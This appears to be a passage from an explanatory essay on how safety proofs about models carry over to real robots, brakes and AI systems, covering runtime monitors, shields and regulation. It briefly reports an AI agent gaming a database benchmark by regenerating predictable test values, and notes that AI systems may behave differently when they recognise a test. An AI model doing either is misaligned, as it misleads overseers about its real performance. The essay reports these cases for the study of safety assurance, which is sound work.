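| Deer added | false | true |

"No crash from free driving" is universal, so closing the lane can't make it false, but adding a new kind of object can. "Always a safe action" has "there exists" after "for all". Closing the lane makes it false, because the only step left from b leads to a crash. It happens to stay true when deer are added, but adding a state from which every step leads to a crash would also make it false.

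In a signature with function symbols, a substructure must also contain the values of those functions on its own elements. For example, the rational numbers form a substructure of the robot's structure, because adding them, multiplying them by rational constants and applying u all give rational numbers. The robot's safety sentence is therefore true over the rational numbers as well. Floating-point numbers do not form a substructure, because floating-point addition rounds its results.

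The converse also holds: a sentence that always stays true in substructures is equivalent to a universal sentence. This is the Łoś–Tarski theorem, due to Tarski and to Łoś (1955), in *On the extending of models (I)*. "Always a safe action" would therefore need a universal equivalent to stay true under every removal of states, and no rewriting can give it one. The converse fails if we consider only finite structures, which William Tait first proved in 1959, according to *Homomorphism Preservation Theorems* (2008). Safety arguments need only the easy directions, which hold for both finite and infinite structures.

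The rule for existential sentences explains why failures generalise better than proofs of safety. Suppose an engineer finds a crash on a test track, and the track is a substructure of the road network. The sentence "there is a state of free driving that leads to a crash" is then true of the whole network. A proof that no such state exists on the track does not rule one out on other roads.

Engineers can make a proof cover some new cases by including them in the domain from the start. Ain, Kole and colleagues do this for a drone's mission policy in *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*. The positions of obstacles, the shapes of no-fly zones and the altitude limits are all variables in the query, so if the query is unsatisfiable, the mission is safe in every permitted environment, including those with fewer hazards. But the model limits the number of obstacles and no-fly zones, and the result doesn't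 cover environments with more.

### Merging states and adding steps

A model often represents many real states as one. A homomorphism is a map from one structure to another that keeps atomic formulas true. It may send several elements to the same element, and relations may hold in the target that did not hold in the original, such as extra steps between states. A homomorphism is surjective if it reaches every element of the target.

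A positive sentence is built from atomic formulas using only "and", "or", "for all" and "there exists". It can't contain "not", or "if", which abbreviates a formula with "not". If a positive sentence is true in a structure, it is true in the target of every surjective homomorphism from that structure. Homomorphisms preserve the truth of atomic formulas by definition, so they also preserve the truth of combinations with "and" and "or". A "there exists" formula stays true because the image of an element that satisfies the condition in the original structure satisfies it in the target. A "for all" formula stays true because every element of the target is the image of an element for which the condition was true.

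Lyndon (1959), in *Properties Preserved Under Homomorphism*, proved the converse, that any sentence preserved by all surjective homomorphisms is equivalent to a positive one. One of Lyndon's examples of a sentence that isn't preserved is the cancellation law, which states that if x + y = x + z, then y = z. The law is true for addition on the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. It becomes false if we merge all the numbers from 1 upwards into a single element "many", because then many + 0 = many + many, but 0 and many are different.

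"Always a safe action" is positive, because we used the symbols Collision and Safe instead of "not". It therefore stays true if the road gains extra steps between existing states, or if we merge states. But the map from the model to the world must send safe states to safe states. It doesn't if the model counts the escape lane as safe and the real lane is a bed of deep gravel in which cars overturn. The map must also be surjective, since a state of the world that no state in the model maps to may have no safe action.

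### Over-approximation

To carry over "No crash from free driving", we need a map in the opposite direction, from the world to the model. The negation of this sentence is equivalent to

∃x ∃y (Free(x) ∧ Next(x, y) ∧ Collision(y))

This sentence is positive and has no "for all", so every homomorphism, surjective or not, keeps it true. If the world had a step from free driving to a crash, the model would have one too. So if the model has no such step, neither does the world.

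A model that allows every real step, and possibly more, is an over-approximation. The argument also covers whole runs, because we can translate any real run into a model run one step at a time. A real run that ended in a crash would therefore give a model run that ended in a crash.

Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, applied this idea to hardware and programs. Their method maps each real state to an abstract one. The abstract system must be able to start in any state that a real starting state maps to, and to step between two abstract states whenever the real system can step between states that map to them. They proved that if a property of the form "on all runs, …" in their temporal logic is true of the abstract system, it is also true of the real one. If it is false of the abstract system, it may be true or false of the real one. They used this method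 to verify a processor component with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states.

We can do the same for the robot by dividing the distances from 2 to 10 metres into eight intervals. Each includes its lower end but not its upper end, except the last, which includes both.

| Interval now (m) | Possible next distances (m) | Next interval in the model (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 2 to 2.5 | 2–3 |
| 3–4 | 2.5 to 3 | 2–3 |
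| 4–5 | 3 to 3.5 | 3–4 |
| 5–6 | 3.5 to 4 | 3–4 |
| 6–7 | 4 to 4.5 | 4–5 |
| 7–8 | 4.5 to 5 | 4–5 |
| 8–9 | 5 to 5.5 | 5–6 |
| 9–10 | 5.5 to 6 | 5–6 or 6–7 |

No step in the eight-element model leads below 2 metres, so the robot is safe for runs of any length, even though its distance can take infinitely many values.

A poor choice of intervals can produce false violations in the model. For example, an interval from 1.5 to 2.5 metres contains both safe and unsafe distances, so the whole interval counts as unsafe. A robot at 3 metres next moves to 2.5 and then to 2.25, which lies in this interval, so the model contains a violation even though the robot never comes closer than 2 metres. The remedy is to split the interval at 2 metres and check again.

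Over-approximation is the wrong match for "Always a safe action", because the safe step in the model may be one of the extra steps that the world lacks. *Symbolic Self-triggered Control of Continuous-time Non-deterministic Systems without Stability Assumptions* (2020) uses a stronger match, an alternating simulation. Every action available in a model state must also be available in the matching real states, and every real result of that action must be close to a result that the model allows. A controller designed for the model then also works for the real system. A closed escape lane violates the first condition. Ice violates the second if the driver can still steer towards the lane but the car slides somewhere else.

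### A sensor that reads too far and a motor that overshoots

The matches so far are exact, apart from the word "close" in the last one. If the robot's sensor always reads 0.5 metres too far, the controller receives x + 0.5 at distance x, so the robot travels 0.5·ReLU(x − 1.5) metres. From 2 metres it travels 0.25 metres and ends up 1.75 metres from the wall, so the original safety sentence is false for this robot. It fails for every starting distance from 2 metres up to, but not including, 2.5 metres.

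A weaker sentence, with 1.5 in place of 2 throughout, is true:

∀x ((1.5 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 10) → 1.5 ≤ x − u(x))

If the robot starts at a distance x of 1.5 metres or more, its next distance is 0.5x + 0.75, which is at least 1.5 exactly when x is. The robot also never moves backwards, so its distance stays between 1.5 and 10 metres for any number of moves.

The limit shifts by exactly the sensor error because the structures for the two robots are isomorphic. Suppose the signature has only ≤, a symbol for the robot's step function, and constants. If we pair each distance x for the original robot with x − 0.5 for the robot with the faulty sensor, paired distances are still paired after each robot takes one step. The constant 2 is paired with 1.5, so "never closer than 2 metres" for the original robot becomes "never closer than 1.5 metres" for the other. This pairing would not be an isomorphism if the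 signature also had +.

By contrast, a motor error that makes the robot travel m times as far as commanded has the same effect as replacing the controller's factor 0.5 with 0.5·m. The original sentence is true for factors up to 1, so the motor can double every movement without harm. The robot then goes straight to the 2-metre line and stops there. If the motor multiplies movements by 2.5, a robot that starts 10 metres from the wall is commanded to travel 4 metres but travels 10 and reaches the wall.

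The size of an error is therefore a poor measure of its danger. Doubling the travel can move the robot 4 metres further than the model predicts without breaking the 2-metre limit. The faulty sensor adds only 0.25 metres to a move, but it does so even when the robot is at the 2-metre line and should stand still, so the robot breaks the limit.

### Margin, model error and sensitivity

If we know only a bound on the error, we need a safety margin that covers the worst case. An approximate simulation relates real and model states that are at most ε apart. From any related pair, the model must be able to match every step of the real system so that the new states are also related. *S³* (2026) distinguishes this forward direction from the reverse, in which the real system must match the model's steps. Safety results need the forward direction. A good match in the reverse direction means the model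 has few unrealistic steps, and so fewer false alarms.

*Approximate Bisimulation and Discretization of Hybrid CSP* (2016) states the resulting margin condition for systems that match in both directions. If every state the model can reach is more than ε from the unsafe states, the real system is safe. *Controller Synthesis for Safety and Reachability via Approximate Bisimulation* (2010) proves a version for choosing a controller. If the designer shrinks the safe set by ε, any controller that keeps the model inside the smaller set keeps the real system inside the original one.

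We still have to find ε, and an error in one step can grow or shrink in later steps. Let e be the largest difference between the real and the modelled result of a single step, measured from the states that the model visits. Let L be the sensitivity of the real system, which means that one step multiplies the difference between two real states by at most L. If the real and modelled states are D apart now, they are at most L·D + e apart after the next step. Starting from the same state, the difference after n steps is at most

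e·(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

The real run is safe for n steps if the model's run stays further than this from the unsafe states. If L is less than 1, the sum never exceeds e/(1 − L), so the same margin works for runs of any length. For the robot with the faulty sensor, e = 0.25 and L = 0.5, so the margin is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 metres, which equals the shift in the limit. To keep the real robot at least 2 metres away, the engineer can design a controller that keeps the model at least 2.5 metres away.

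Sensitivity matters far more than a small model error. Here is how far apart the real and modelled states can be after 50 steps if each step adds an error of 1 centimetre:

| Sensitivity L | Largest possible difference |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.9 centimetres |
| 1 | 50 centimetres |
| 1.1 | 11.6 metres |

Engineers usually know the model's sensitivity better than the real system's. The formula also works with the model's sensitivity if e covers every state the real system visits, but the bound can be much looser. Below 2 metres the modelled robot stands still, so a step there leaves differences unchanged, and L is 1. The bound then grows by 0.25 metres with every move, although the real difference never exceeds 0.5 metres.

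The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A motor that doubles every movement has an error of 4 metres at a distance of 10 metres, so the formula requires a margin of at least 4 metres, although the robot is safe without one. A large margin can also make the proof impossible. *A New Simulation Metric to Determine Safe Environments and Controllers* (2019) expands the obstacles and shrinks the goal region by the distance between model and system. If that distance is large, few environments have a controller that can be proved safe.

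One remedy is to let the error bound depend on the state and the action. For the doubling motor, the bound would be 4 metres at 10 metres and zero at 2 metres, which is enough to prove the robot safe. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, trained a neural network to give such a bound on the difference between a mathematical model and a detailed simulator.

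Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, showed that such bounds can fail if they ignore randomness. They tested a controller for a small wheeled robot, designed on the assumption that the simulator always gives the same result for the same state and action. In 1,000 simulated runs from one starting point, 44 ended in a collision, because the simulator's sensors and motors behave slightly differently each time.

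Their new method measures the difference repeatedly at sample points and averages the results. To cover the states between these points, it adds an allowance equal to the largest distance from any state to its nearest sample, multiplied by a sum of sensitivities. For example, if no state is more than 1 centimetre from a sample and the sensitivities add up to 3, the allowance is 3 centimetres. It also adds a term for the error in the averages. The bound holds with a stated probability and applies to the average next state, so individual runs can deviate further. The method also needs reliable values for the sensitivities, which Sangeerth and colleagues suggest estimating from data. They tested it only in simulators, which they assumed closely resemble reality.

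### Conformance tests on a car brake

Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, compared models with a car brake on a test bench. They wanted a reachset-conformant model, meaning that for every permitted start and input, the outputs the model allows at each moment include every output the real system can produce. This is over-approximation applied to measurable outputs, so a proof that such a model avoids the unsafe outputs carries over to the brake.

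A laboratory can test only a few of the infinitely many cases the definition covers. Lützow and colleagues recorded eight emergency stops from 100 kilometres per hour, each for 1.5 seconds. The conditions included cold and hot brakes, water on the disc, and a disc that had corroded for several days. A conventional model that predicts a single outcome fitted these conditions poorly. Fitted to six of the tests together, it had an average squared error for brake pressure roughly 8 to 17 times that of models fitted to single tests.

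They then added an uncertain term at six places in the equations and used linear programming to choose limits for these terms that kept the predicted range as narrow as possible while still enclosing every measurement from the six tests. Three of the six limits were zero. The model also enclosed the two tests that the researchers had held back, which is encouraging but limited evidence.

After the researchers doubled the pressure controller's gain in the software, which made it respond more strongly, pressure built up faster. In a ninth test, the old model did not enclose part of the measured curve between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds. A safety proof based on that model would no longer have applied to the brake, even though every step was still correct.

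Lützow and colleagues updated the model by widening two of the limits, from 1.30 to 1.71 and from 0.27 to 0.73. The new model encloses the ninth test by construction, so that test can't serve as independent evidence for it. Under this method, engineers who must assess a change before they have new measurements can widen the limits by judgement, but they then have no statistical guarantee.

When there is a guarantee, it takes the form of a lower bound on the expected probability that the model will enclose a new test:

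1 − (number of fitted limits)/(number of tests + 1)

With six limits and six tests, this gives 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. A 99% guarantee would need 599 tests. The new test must also be run under the same kind of conditions as the recorded ones. All eight stops used the same commanded pressure, so they guarantee nothing about gentler braking. Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that useful guarantees would require many more tests and more varied inputs.

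They also prove that conformance carries over when engineers connect components in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. For two components in series, the first component's real output is among the outputs its model allows. If the second model accepts all of these as inputs, its outputs must include the second component's real output. Different teams can therefore model their components separately, provided that the description of the connection is also correct or allows more than the real connection does.

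The researchers used this result to join a neural-network model of the brake's hydraulics to a model of its friction. The combined model enclosed the measurements but predicted a wider range than the friction model alone. The statistical bound uses the total number of fitted limits, which is 21 (18 for the hydraulics and 3 for the friction). With eight tests, the formula gives 1 − 21/9, which is negative and so guarantees nothing about the next stop.

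## Stating and monitoring the assumptions about deployment

When engineers doubled the gain of the brake's pressure controller, the model no longer fit the brake, and only a new measurement revealed this. A proof can't be used to detect such a mismatch, because it is about the model. Engineers who want to rely on a proof after deployment therefore have to write down the conditions that link the model to the real system, and keep checking them.

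### Abstract and operational guarantees

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, set out a scheme for this. An abstract guarantee is a property proved of the model. An operational guarantee is the corresponding property of the deployed system in its environment. An assumption is a statement about the model and the deployed system together, and it connects the two guarantees:

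(abstract guarantee ∧ assumption) → operational guarantee

For the robot, the abstract guarantee is that the modelled robot never comes closer than 2 metres to the wall. The assumption could be that the real sensor reads the true distance and that the motor never moves the robot backwards or further than commanded. The operational guarantee is that this robot, in this building, stays at least 2 metres from the wall. A verifier can establish the abstract guarantee, but only measurements on the robot can support the assumption.

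In this scheme, the assumptions must together be sufficient for the guarantee. They are often not necessary, although Li and colleagues define an assumption as a necessary condition. For example, a motor that doubles every movement violates the assumption about the motor, yet the robot still stops at the 2-metre line.

They also require every assumption to be satisfiable and falsifiable, so some situation must make it true and some possible observation must count against it. "The environment behaves reasonably" is not falsifiable, and they left such statements out of their survey.

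The survey covers 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance from 2014 to 2024, which contain 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. An assumption can have several tags, and there were 637 tags in all:

| Subject of the assumption | Share of tags |
|---|---|
| Modelling, such as how the model simplifies the system and where it is accurate | 53.8% |
| External constraints, such as other agents, human behaviour and faults | 19.0% |
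| Physical conditions, such as starting states, motor limits and timing | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

Safety was the most common guarantee. Yet perception made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind feasibility or performance guarantees. Assumptions about the neural networks were also rare. A good counterexample is a paper by Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay, which states exactly how many measurements may be missing in any interval of a given length.

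Engineers may pay more attention to sensors than the 8.5% indicates. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some assumptions about sensing may have been counted under their broadest tag, "system abstraction", that their sample probably has too few perception papers, and that authors may omit assumptions to save space.

### Assumptions as "if" clauses

Most of the assumptions in the survey use arithmetic, logical connectives and quantifiers, so they can often go straight into a first-order sentence. Suppose the robot's sensor is off by at most 0.1 metres. With x for the true distance and z for the reading, the sentence is

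∀x ∀z ((1.9 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 10 ∧ |z − x| ≤ 0.1) → 1.9 ≤ x − u(z))

This is true because the reading is at most x + 0.1, so the robot travels at most 0.5·(x − 1.9) metres, which is half of its distance to the 1.9-metre line.

Suppose dirt makes the sensor read 0.5 metres too far, which can bring the robot from 2 metres to 1.75. Such a reading is outside the assumed range and does not satisfy the "if" clause, so the sentence is still true but guarantees nothing about the robot's behaviour in this case.

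Adding an assumption can never make such a sentence false, so an engineer can always make a failed proof succeed by assuming more. In the extreme case the assumptions contradict each other, and the sentence becomes true for every controller, as it does with a mistyped limit in a query. Suppose the clause already assumes |z − x| ≤ 0.1, and a colleague notices that the sensor sits 0.3 metres behind the front bumper and adds z = x + 0.3. No values satisfy both assumptions, so the sentence would be true even if it ended with "the next distance is at least 1,000 metres". Logicians call such a sentence vacuously true. Each assumption is satisfiable by itself, so checking them one at a time would not reveal the problem.

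Several checks can detect vacuity:

- Ask the verifier for values that satisfy the whole "if" clause, without the safety condition. If there are none, the proof is worthless.
- Repeat the proof with a controller known to be unsafe, such as the robot's with a factor of 1.5. If that proof succeeds too, the assumptions are excluding the failures.
- Remove one assumption at a time. If the proof still succeeds, it did not need that assumption.
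- Compare the clause with recordings from real runs. A clause can be satisfiable and still exclude most of what happens in practice.

Properties of whole runs can also be vacuous. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) considers limits on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Calculating jerk requires four consecutive positions, so a run with only three satisfies every jerk limit. A test that stops after three positions therefore provides no evidence about jerk.

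### Changes after certification

Even a well-chosen assumption can become false later. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) surveys what goes wrong when large models control robots using on-board computers. Calibration and clocks drift over long deployments, processors slow down when they get hot, and other programs delay the controller's calculations. Controllers that generate movements by repeatedly removing noise often update only once or twice a second unless engineers shorten the process.

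Delays matter because the step function assumes a new action in every control period. If the robot repeats its last command whenever an update is late, two late updates in a row can cause a crash. If it starts 10 metres from the wall and repeats a 4-metre move twice, it reaches the wall during the third move.

New agents can also invalidate a proof. If someone walks between the robot and the wall, the robot may hit them and still satisfy the sentence by staying more than 2 metres from the wall, because the sentence has no variable for a person. Engineers can add one, but only if they anticipate that someone might be there.

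An attacker can use inputs outside the modelled set. A robustness proof may cover every change of up to 0.01 in each pixel, but an attacker can hold up a printed sign or send the controller false measurements. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) examines false-measurement attacks on learned controllers in mobile-phone networks.

Finally, the controller may change. After retraining, engineers can verify the new network or base the guarantee on a separate component that checks every network output.

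### Deriving a monitor from the verified model

Such a component is called a runtime monitor. ModelPlex, the tool behind VerSAILLE, was originally used to derive such monitors from safety proofs. Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer published it in 2016.

Suppose the robot's motor delivers between 75% and 125% of the commanded travel a. The robot is then safe if

0 ≤ a ∧ a ≤ 0.8·(x − 2)

because even a 25% overshoot takes it no further than the 2-metre line. The monitor checks this condition before each move.

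After the move, it checks whether the model allows what happened. With x⁺ for the new distance, the question is whether some permitted motor error m explains it:

∃m (0.75 ≤ m ∧ m ≤ 1.25 ∧ x⁺ = x − m·a)

Quantifier elimination removes m and leaves x − 1.25·a ≤ x⁺ ≤ x − 0.75·a, which a small processor can evaluate immediately. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) describes the general procedure, which turns the body of the model's control loop into a check of whether one pass through it could have produced the observed values. A theorem guarantees that passing this check preserves safety.

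Here are three cases in which the robot is 6 metres from the wall:

| Proposed travel | Permitted travel | Expected next distance | Measured next distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 3.2 | 3.5 to 4.5 | 4.1 | both checks pass |
| 3.5 | 0 to 3.2 | – | – | the monitor blocks the move |
| 2 | 0 to 3.2 | 3.5 to 4.5 | 3.2 | the model no longer fits |

When a check fails, the monitor switches to a fallback, which for this robot is standing still. In the last case, the floor may be slippery, but the robot is still 3.2 metres away and can stop safely. If it had slid to 1.5 metres, the check would have failed only after the robot had broken the limit. The fallback has its own assumptions, such as working brakes.

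Like ModelPlex, the older Simplex architecture switches from an unverified controller to a verified one. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that ModelPlex, unlike Simplex, derives its monitors from the verified model, with a proof that they are correct, and checks the model as well as the controller.

Zheng and colleagues point out that not every verified property can be monitored. For example, the claim that the robot will eventually come within 4 metres of the wall cannot fail at any particular moment, because it may still come true later.

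### Shields, and requirements no shield can meet

A shield restricts or corrects the actions a controller proposes while interfering as little as possible. Cano and colleagues compute one by treating control as a game between the controller and its environment. The shield permits an action only if the controller can still guarantee safety afterwards, whatever the environment does. In their example, a car with limited acceleration drives between two walls, and the shield has to stop it from approaching a wall too fast to brake in time.

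Sometimes no shield exists. Contradictory assumptions make a proof trivially easy, but contradictory requirements make a shield impossible. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, give an example in which the environment chooses a whole number x at each step and the shield answers with a whole number y:

- If x is less than 2, the next y must be greater than 1.
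- If x is at least 2, the current y must be less than x.

The environment wins by playing 1 and then 2, because the second y would have to lie strictly between 1 and 2. A solver can find these moves by deciding a sentence of the form "there exist x₀ and x₁ such that, for all y₀ and y₁, the requirements fail". Over the real numbers, however, a shield that always outputs 1.5 meets both requirements.

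### What a monitor cannot see

A monitor compares the model with measurements, so it cannot detect some faults, such as a sensor that always reads 0.5 metres too far. As the robot moves from 2 metres to 1.75, the readings go from 2.5 to 2.25, as the model predicts. Every later check also passes as the robot approaches 1.5 metres. Comparing this sensor's readings with each other cannot reveal the error, but an independent second sensor could.

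Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a general limit. Suppose an action is safe in one state and unsafe in another. Let α be the monitor's risk of approving an unsafe action, and β the chance that it refuses the action when it is safe. Let δ measure how well the monitor's information distinguishes the two states, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Then

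α + β + δ ≥ 1

When the robot's sensor reads 2.5, moving 0.25 metres is safe if the sensor is accurate and unsafe if it is faulty. If nothing else distinguishes the two cases, δ is 0, and a monitor that approves the unsafe move at most 1% of the time can approve the safe one at most 1% of the time. With δ = 0.3, the limit on approving the safe move rises to 31%. This limit applies to any algorithm, but better sensors can raise it by increasing δ.

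### Acting while a safe action remains

A monitor must also trip before the system leaves the recoverable set, the states from which the fallback can still prevent a failure. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* distinguishes this set from the safe set, where nothing has gone wrong yet. According to the paper, designers of monitors commonly confuse the two.

Suppose a quantity must stay below 10. It grows by 20% at every step, and the fallback can lower it by at most 1.5 per step. At 7.5 the growth is exactly 1.5, so the fallback can bring the quantity down only from values below 7.5. If the fallback starts at 9, which is still safe, the quantity rises to 9.3, 9.66 and then 10.09, even with the maximum reduction at every step. Even a monitor that doesn't trigger the fallback at 7 may be too late, because the quantity can reach 8.4 before the next check.

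The paper also requires the fallback to have more control authority than the learned controller. Otherwise the fallback may be unable to undo what the learned controller has done.

### Retries and retraining

Many planners propose another action when the monitor rejects one. If each check wrongly approves an unsafe action 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong approval is 40% for ten unsafe proposals and 92% for fifty. Wan and colleagues stress that this can happen without malice if the planner just keeps proposing actions. In practice the errors may not be independent, and if they always occurred together, retrying would add no risk.

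Their remedy is to approve a whole set of actions before seeing any proposals. Suppose the monitor estimates that the robot is between 5.8 and 6.2 metres from the wall. It can then permit any travel of up to 0.8·(5.8 − 2) = 3.04 metres, which is safe at every distance in that range. An unsafe action can get through only if the estimate is wrong, however many actions the controller proposes.

The total risk over a run is at most the sum of the risks at each step, plus the risk that the safety analysis behind the monitor doesn't hold. If the estimate is wrong at most once in 100,000 steps, its errors add at most 1 percentage point to the total risk of a 1,000-step run.

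This bound remains valid if someone retrains the controller or replaces it during a run, even with a malicious one. A worse controller may stall the robot more often, but it doesn't raise the bound. This requires that the controller have no other way to reach the motor and no influence over the set of permitted actions.

### Recent monitors

*LabGuard* (2026) turns written laboratory rules into monitors for robots. In simulated laboratory tasks, its monitors intervened at most 0.5% of the time and did not reduce the robots' success. This shows that the monitors rarely interfere, but not that they catch violations, since a monitor that never intervened would have an even lower rate. The system's own safety layer counted the violations, and an independent check covered only one experiment, on pouring.

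*LeanSafeHRC* (2026) gives machine-checked proofs that a monitor for robots working alongside people always selects the least restrictive action its safety policy permits. These proofs concern the monitor's response to the risk it has assessed, so they do not guarantee safety if the sensors miss a person.

A monitor can also take over part of the verification. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes one that computes which states a system might reach next and checks a neural safety certificate, such as a barrier function, only there. In a simulated satellite rendezvous, it detected violations with little extra computation. The monitor doesn't need access to the controller, but it provides no assurance about regions the system has not yet approached.

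### Operating domains in regulation

Road-vehicle rules express many of these assumptions as an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which an automated driving system is designed to work. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to declare an ODD. The vehicle must recognise conditions such as rain, snow, fog, light, time of day, lane markings and type of road.

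The regulation also governs what happens at the boundary of the domain, which an "if" clause does not. The vehicle must detect when a condition no longer holds, anticipate leaving the domain, and bring itself to a safe stop when it reaches the boundary. Braking should normally not exceed 4 metres per second squared. Stopping from 50 kilometres per hour at that rate takes about 24 metres, so a vehicle that detects the boundary only on reaching it will stop outside its domain.

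The regulation also covers changes after approval. Manufacturers must have processes to handle worn sensors and new traffic situations, and must identify the approved software. The vehicle's records must show which software version was running when an event occurred. None of this requires a formal proof. The manufacturer sets the boundaries of the domain.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, an amendment of March 2026, adds rules for automated valet parking. The system must check the conditions of its domain before it activates, and the operating manual must include a process for assessing planned changes to that domain. The manufacturer must also specify the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to, which makes one assumption about perception explicit.

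A United Nations forum adopted the first worldwide regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the draft of one of them. It requires manufacturers to declare the geographic limits, roads, weather, lighting and traffic for which a system is intended, to monitor vehicles in service, and to report safety-relevant events to the authorities. A separate regulation on vehicle approval, No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months.

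Aviation is at an earlier stage. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, but these are not yet rules. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, a second proposal, planned for 2026, was to apply them to particular areas of aviation. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) shows how developers of a collision-avoidance system could meet EASA's objectives. They first define an operational domain for the whole system and then derive a separate operational design domain for its learned component.

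Industry standards are also incomplete. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) planned to publish guidelines in June 2026 for aircraft systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists June 2027 as the target date for a report on what those guidelines lack for reinforcement learning.

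## The dispute over guarantees that hold relative to a model

Monitors and declared operating domains help engineers notice when a model stops fitting the world, but they don't turn a proof about the model into a proof about the world. Researchers have argued since the 1980s about how much a proof about a model is worth, and the argument now extends to AI systems far more capable than a robot that stops in front of a wall.

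### Smith, Fetzer and the replies

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland picked up the rising moon and reported a large Soviet missile attack. Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, opened *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) with this incident. A proof that the program met its specification would not have prevented the alarm, because nobody had thought of the moon when specifying the system.

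Smith argued that a so-called proof of correctness shows only that two descriptions, the program and its specification, are consistent with each other. Both depend on a model that leaves out most of the world. Some omission is unavoidable, since nobody can reason about everything at once. But the computer acts in the whole world, including the parts its designers left out.

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that we can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is an abstract object. Running a program, however, is a physical process, and only observation can support a claim about what a physical machine will do. A proof about the machine can therefore show only that the output will be correct if the chip carries out each instruction as the axioms describe.

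Ten computer scientists replied in the journal that had published Fetzer's article, calling the article irresponsible and dangerous and objecting that it misrepresented what people in the field claimed for their proofs. But customers did sometimes hear stronger claims. The British Ministry of Defence promoted VIPER, a microprocessor for safety-critical uses, as having a proof of its design. Avra Cohn, who had worked on that proof, pointed out in 1989 that logic applies only to descriptions of a chip and of its designers' intentions, not to the physical chip or the intentions themselves. A company that had licensed VIPER later sued the ministry over the claims about the proof, but went into liquidation before a court could decide.

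In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) apply the old argument to software written by AI agents. They distinguish a requirement gap, between what people want and what they have written down, from a model gap, between the assumed environment and the real one. In one of their examples, an agent had to speed up a database. It got a sixfold gain by storing only a seed and using it to regenerate the benchmark's predictable test values on request. The requirements did not say that the database must keep whatever its users put in, and the benchmark did not resemble real use. A machine-checked proof would not have fixed either problem.

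### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes using conditional proofs for powerful AI systems. The approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world and how uncertain those effects are. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In Tarski's terms, these are a structure, a sentence and a means of deciding whether the sentence is true, though the sentence will often limit the probability of harm instead of excluding harm.

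The first argument for this approach is that testing has limits, which are worse for a system that may recognise a test and behave differently in it. A certificate also puts the assumptions in writing, so other people can challenge them. And because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, people could let an AI system they don't trust write the proof.

The world model does not have to be perfect. It can over-approximate the real system, and it can cover a single narrow task. If measurements contradict it during deployment, a monitor can switch to a safe fallback.

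Dalrymple set up Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, to develop the approach. Of its three components, the verifier has advanced the most as of 2026, because AI systems now write enormous proofs, while world models lag far behind. Researchers have analysed a simulated car that brakes for one stationary obstacle, but even there they could not decide every starting state. Krentsel and colleagues conclude that when agents write critical real-world systems from scratch, those systems still need safeguards beyond the proof.

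Other safety researchers give proof a more modest role. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists formal verification as one kind of evidence alongside others such as expert judgement, and judges it partly by how well the verified model matches the implemented system. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus*, separate verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?") and require both for assurance. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark helped plan that document and also co-wrote the 2024 proposal, so the proposal's supporters do not think a proof can replace validation.

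### The critics' case

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that guarantees about the physical world can at best concern rough approximations of it. The threats that worry people most, such as an engineered pandemic, involve human bodies and societies, which nobody can model nearly as well as an engineer can model a brake.

Over-approximation does not solve this problem. Suppose an AI system manages an outbreak that starts with one case, and the specification allows at most 1,000 cases after 30 days. If experts know only that cases grow by between 10% and 30% a day, the model must include outcomes from about 17 to 2,600 cases, so the proof fails. If growth is fixed at 20% a day, the model predicts about 237 cases and the proof succeeds, but nobody knows whether the real growth rate is 20%.

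Writing the specification is just as difficult, because there is no agreed formal definition of harm. Krentsel and colleagues explain that more work on requirements won't necessarily produce one, because people can often judge a particular outcome without being able to state the rule behind their judgement, and they discover some of what they want only when they see the system at work. For example, a company may realise that it wants human approval for large refunds only after an agent has paid one. A neural network could learn to predict people's judgements, but two networks can match every recorded judgement and still make different predictions about new cases.

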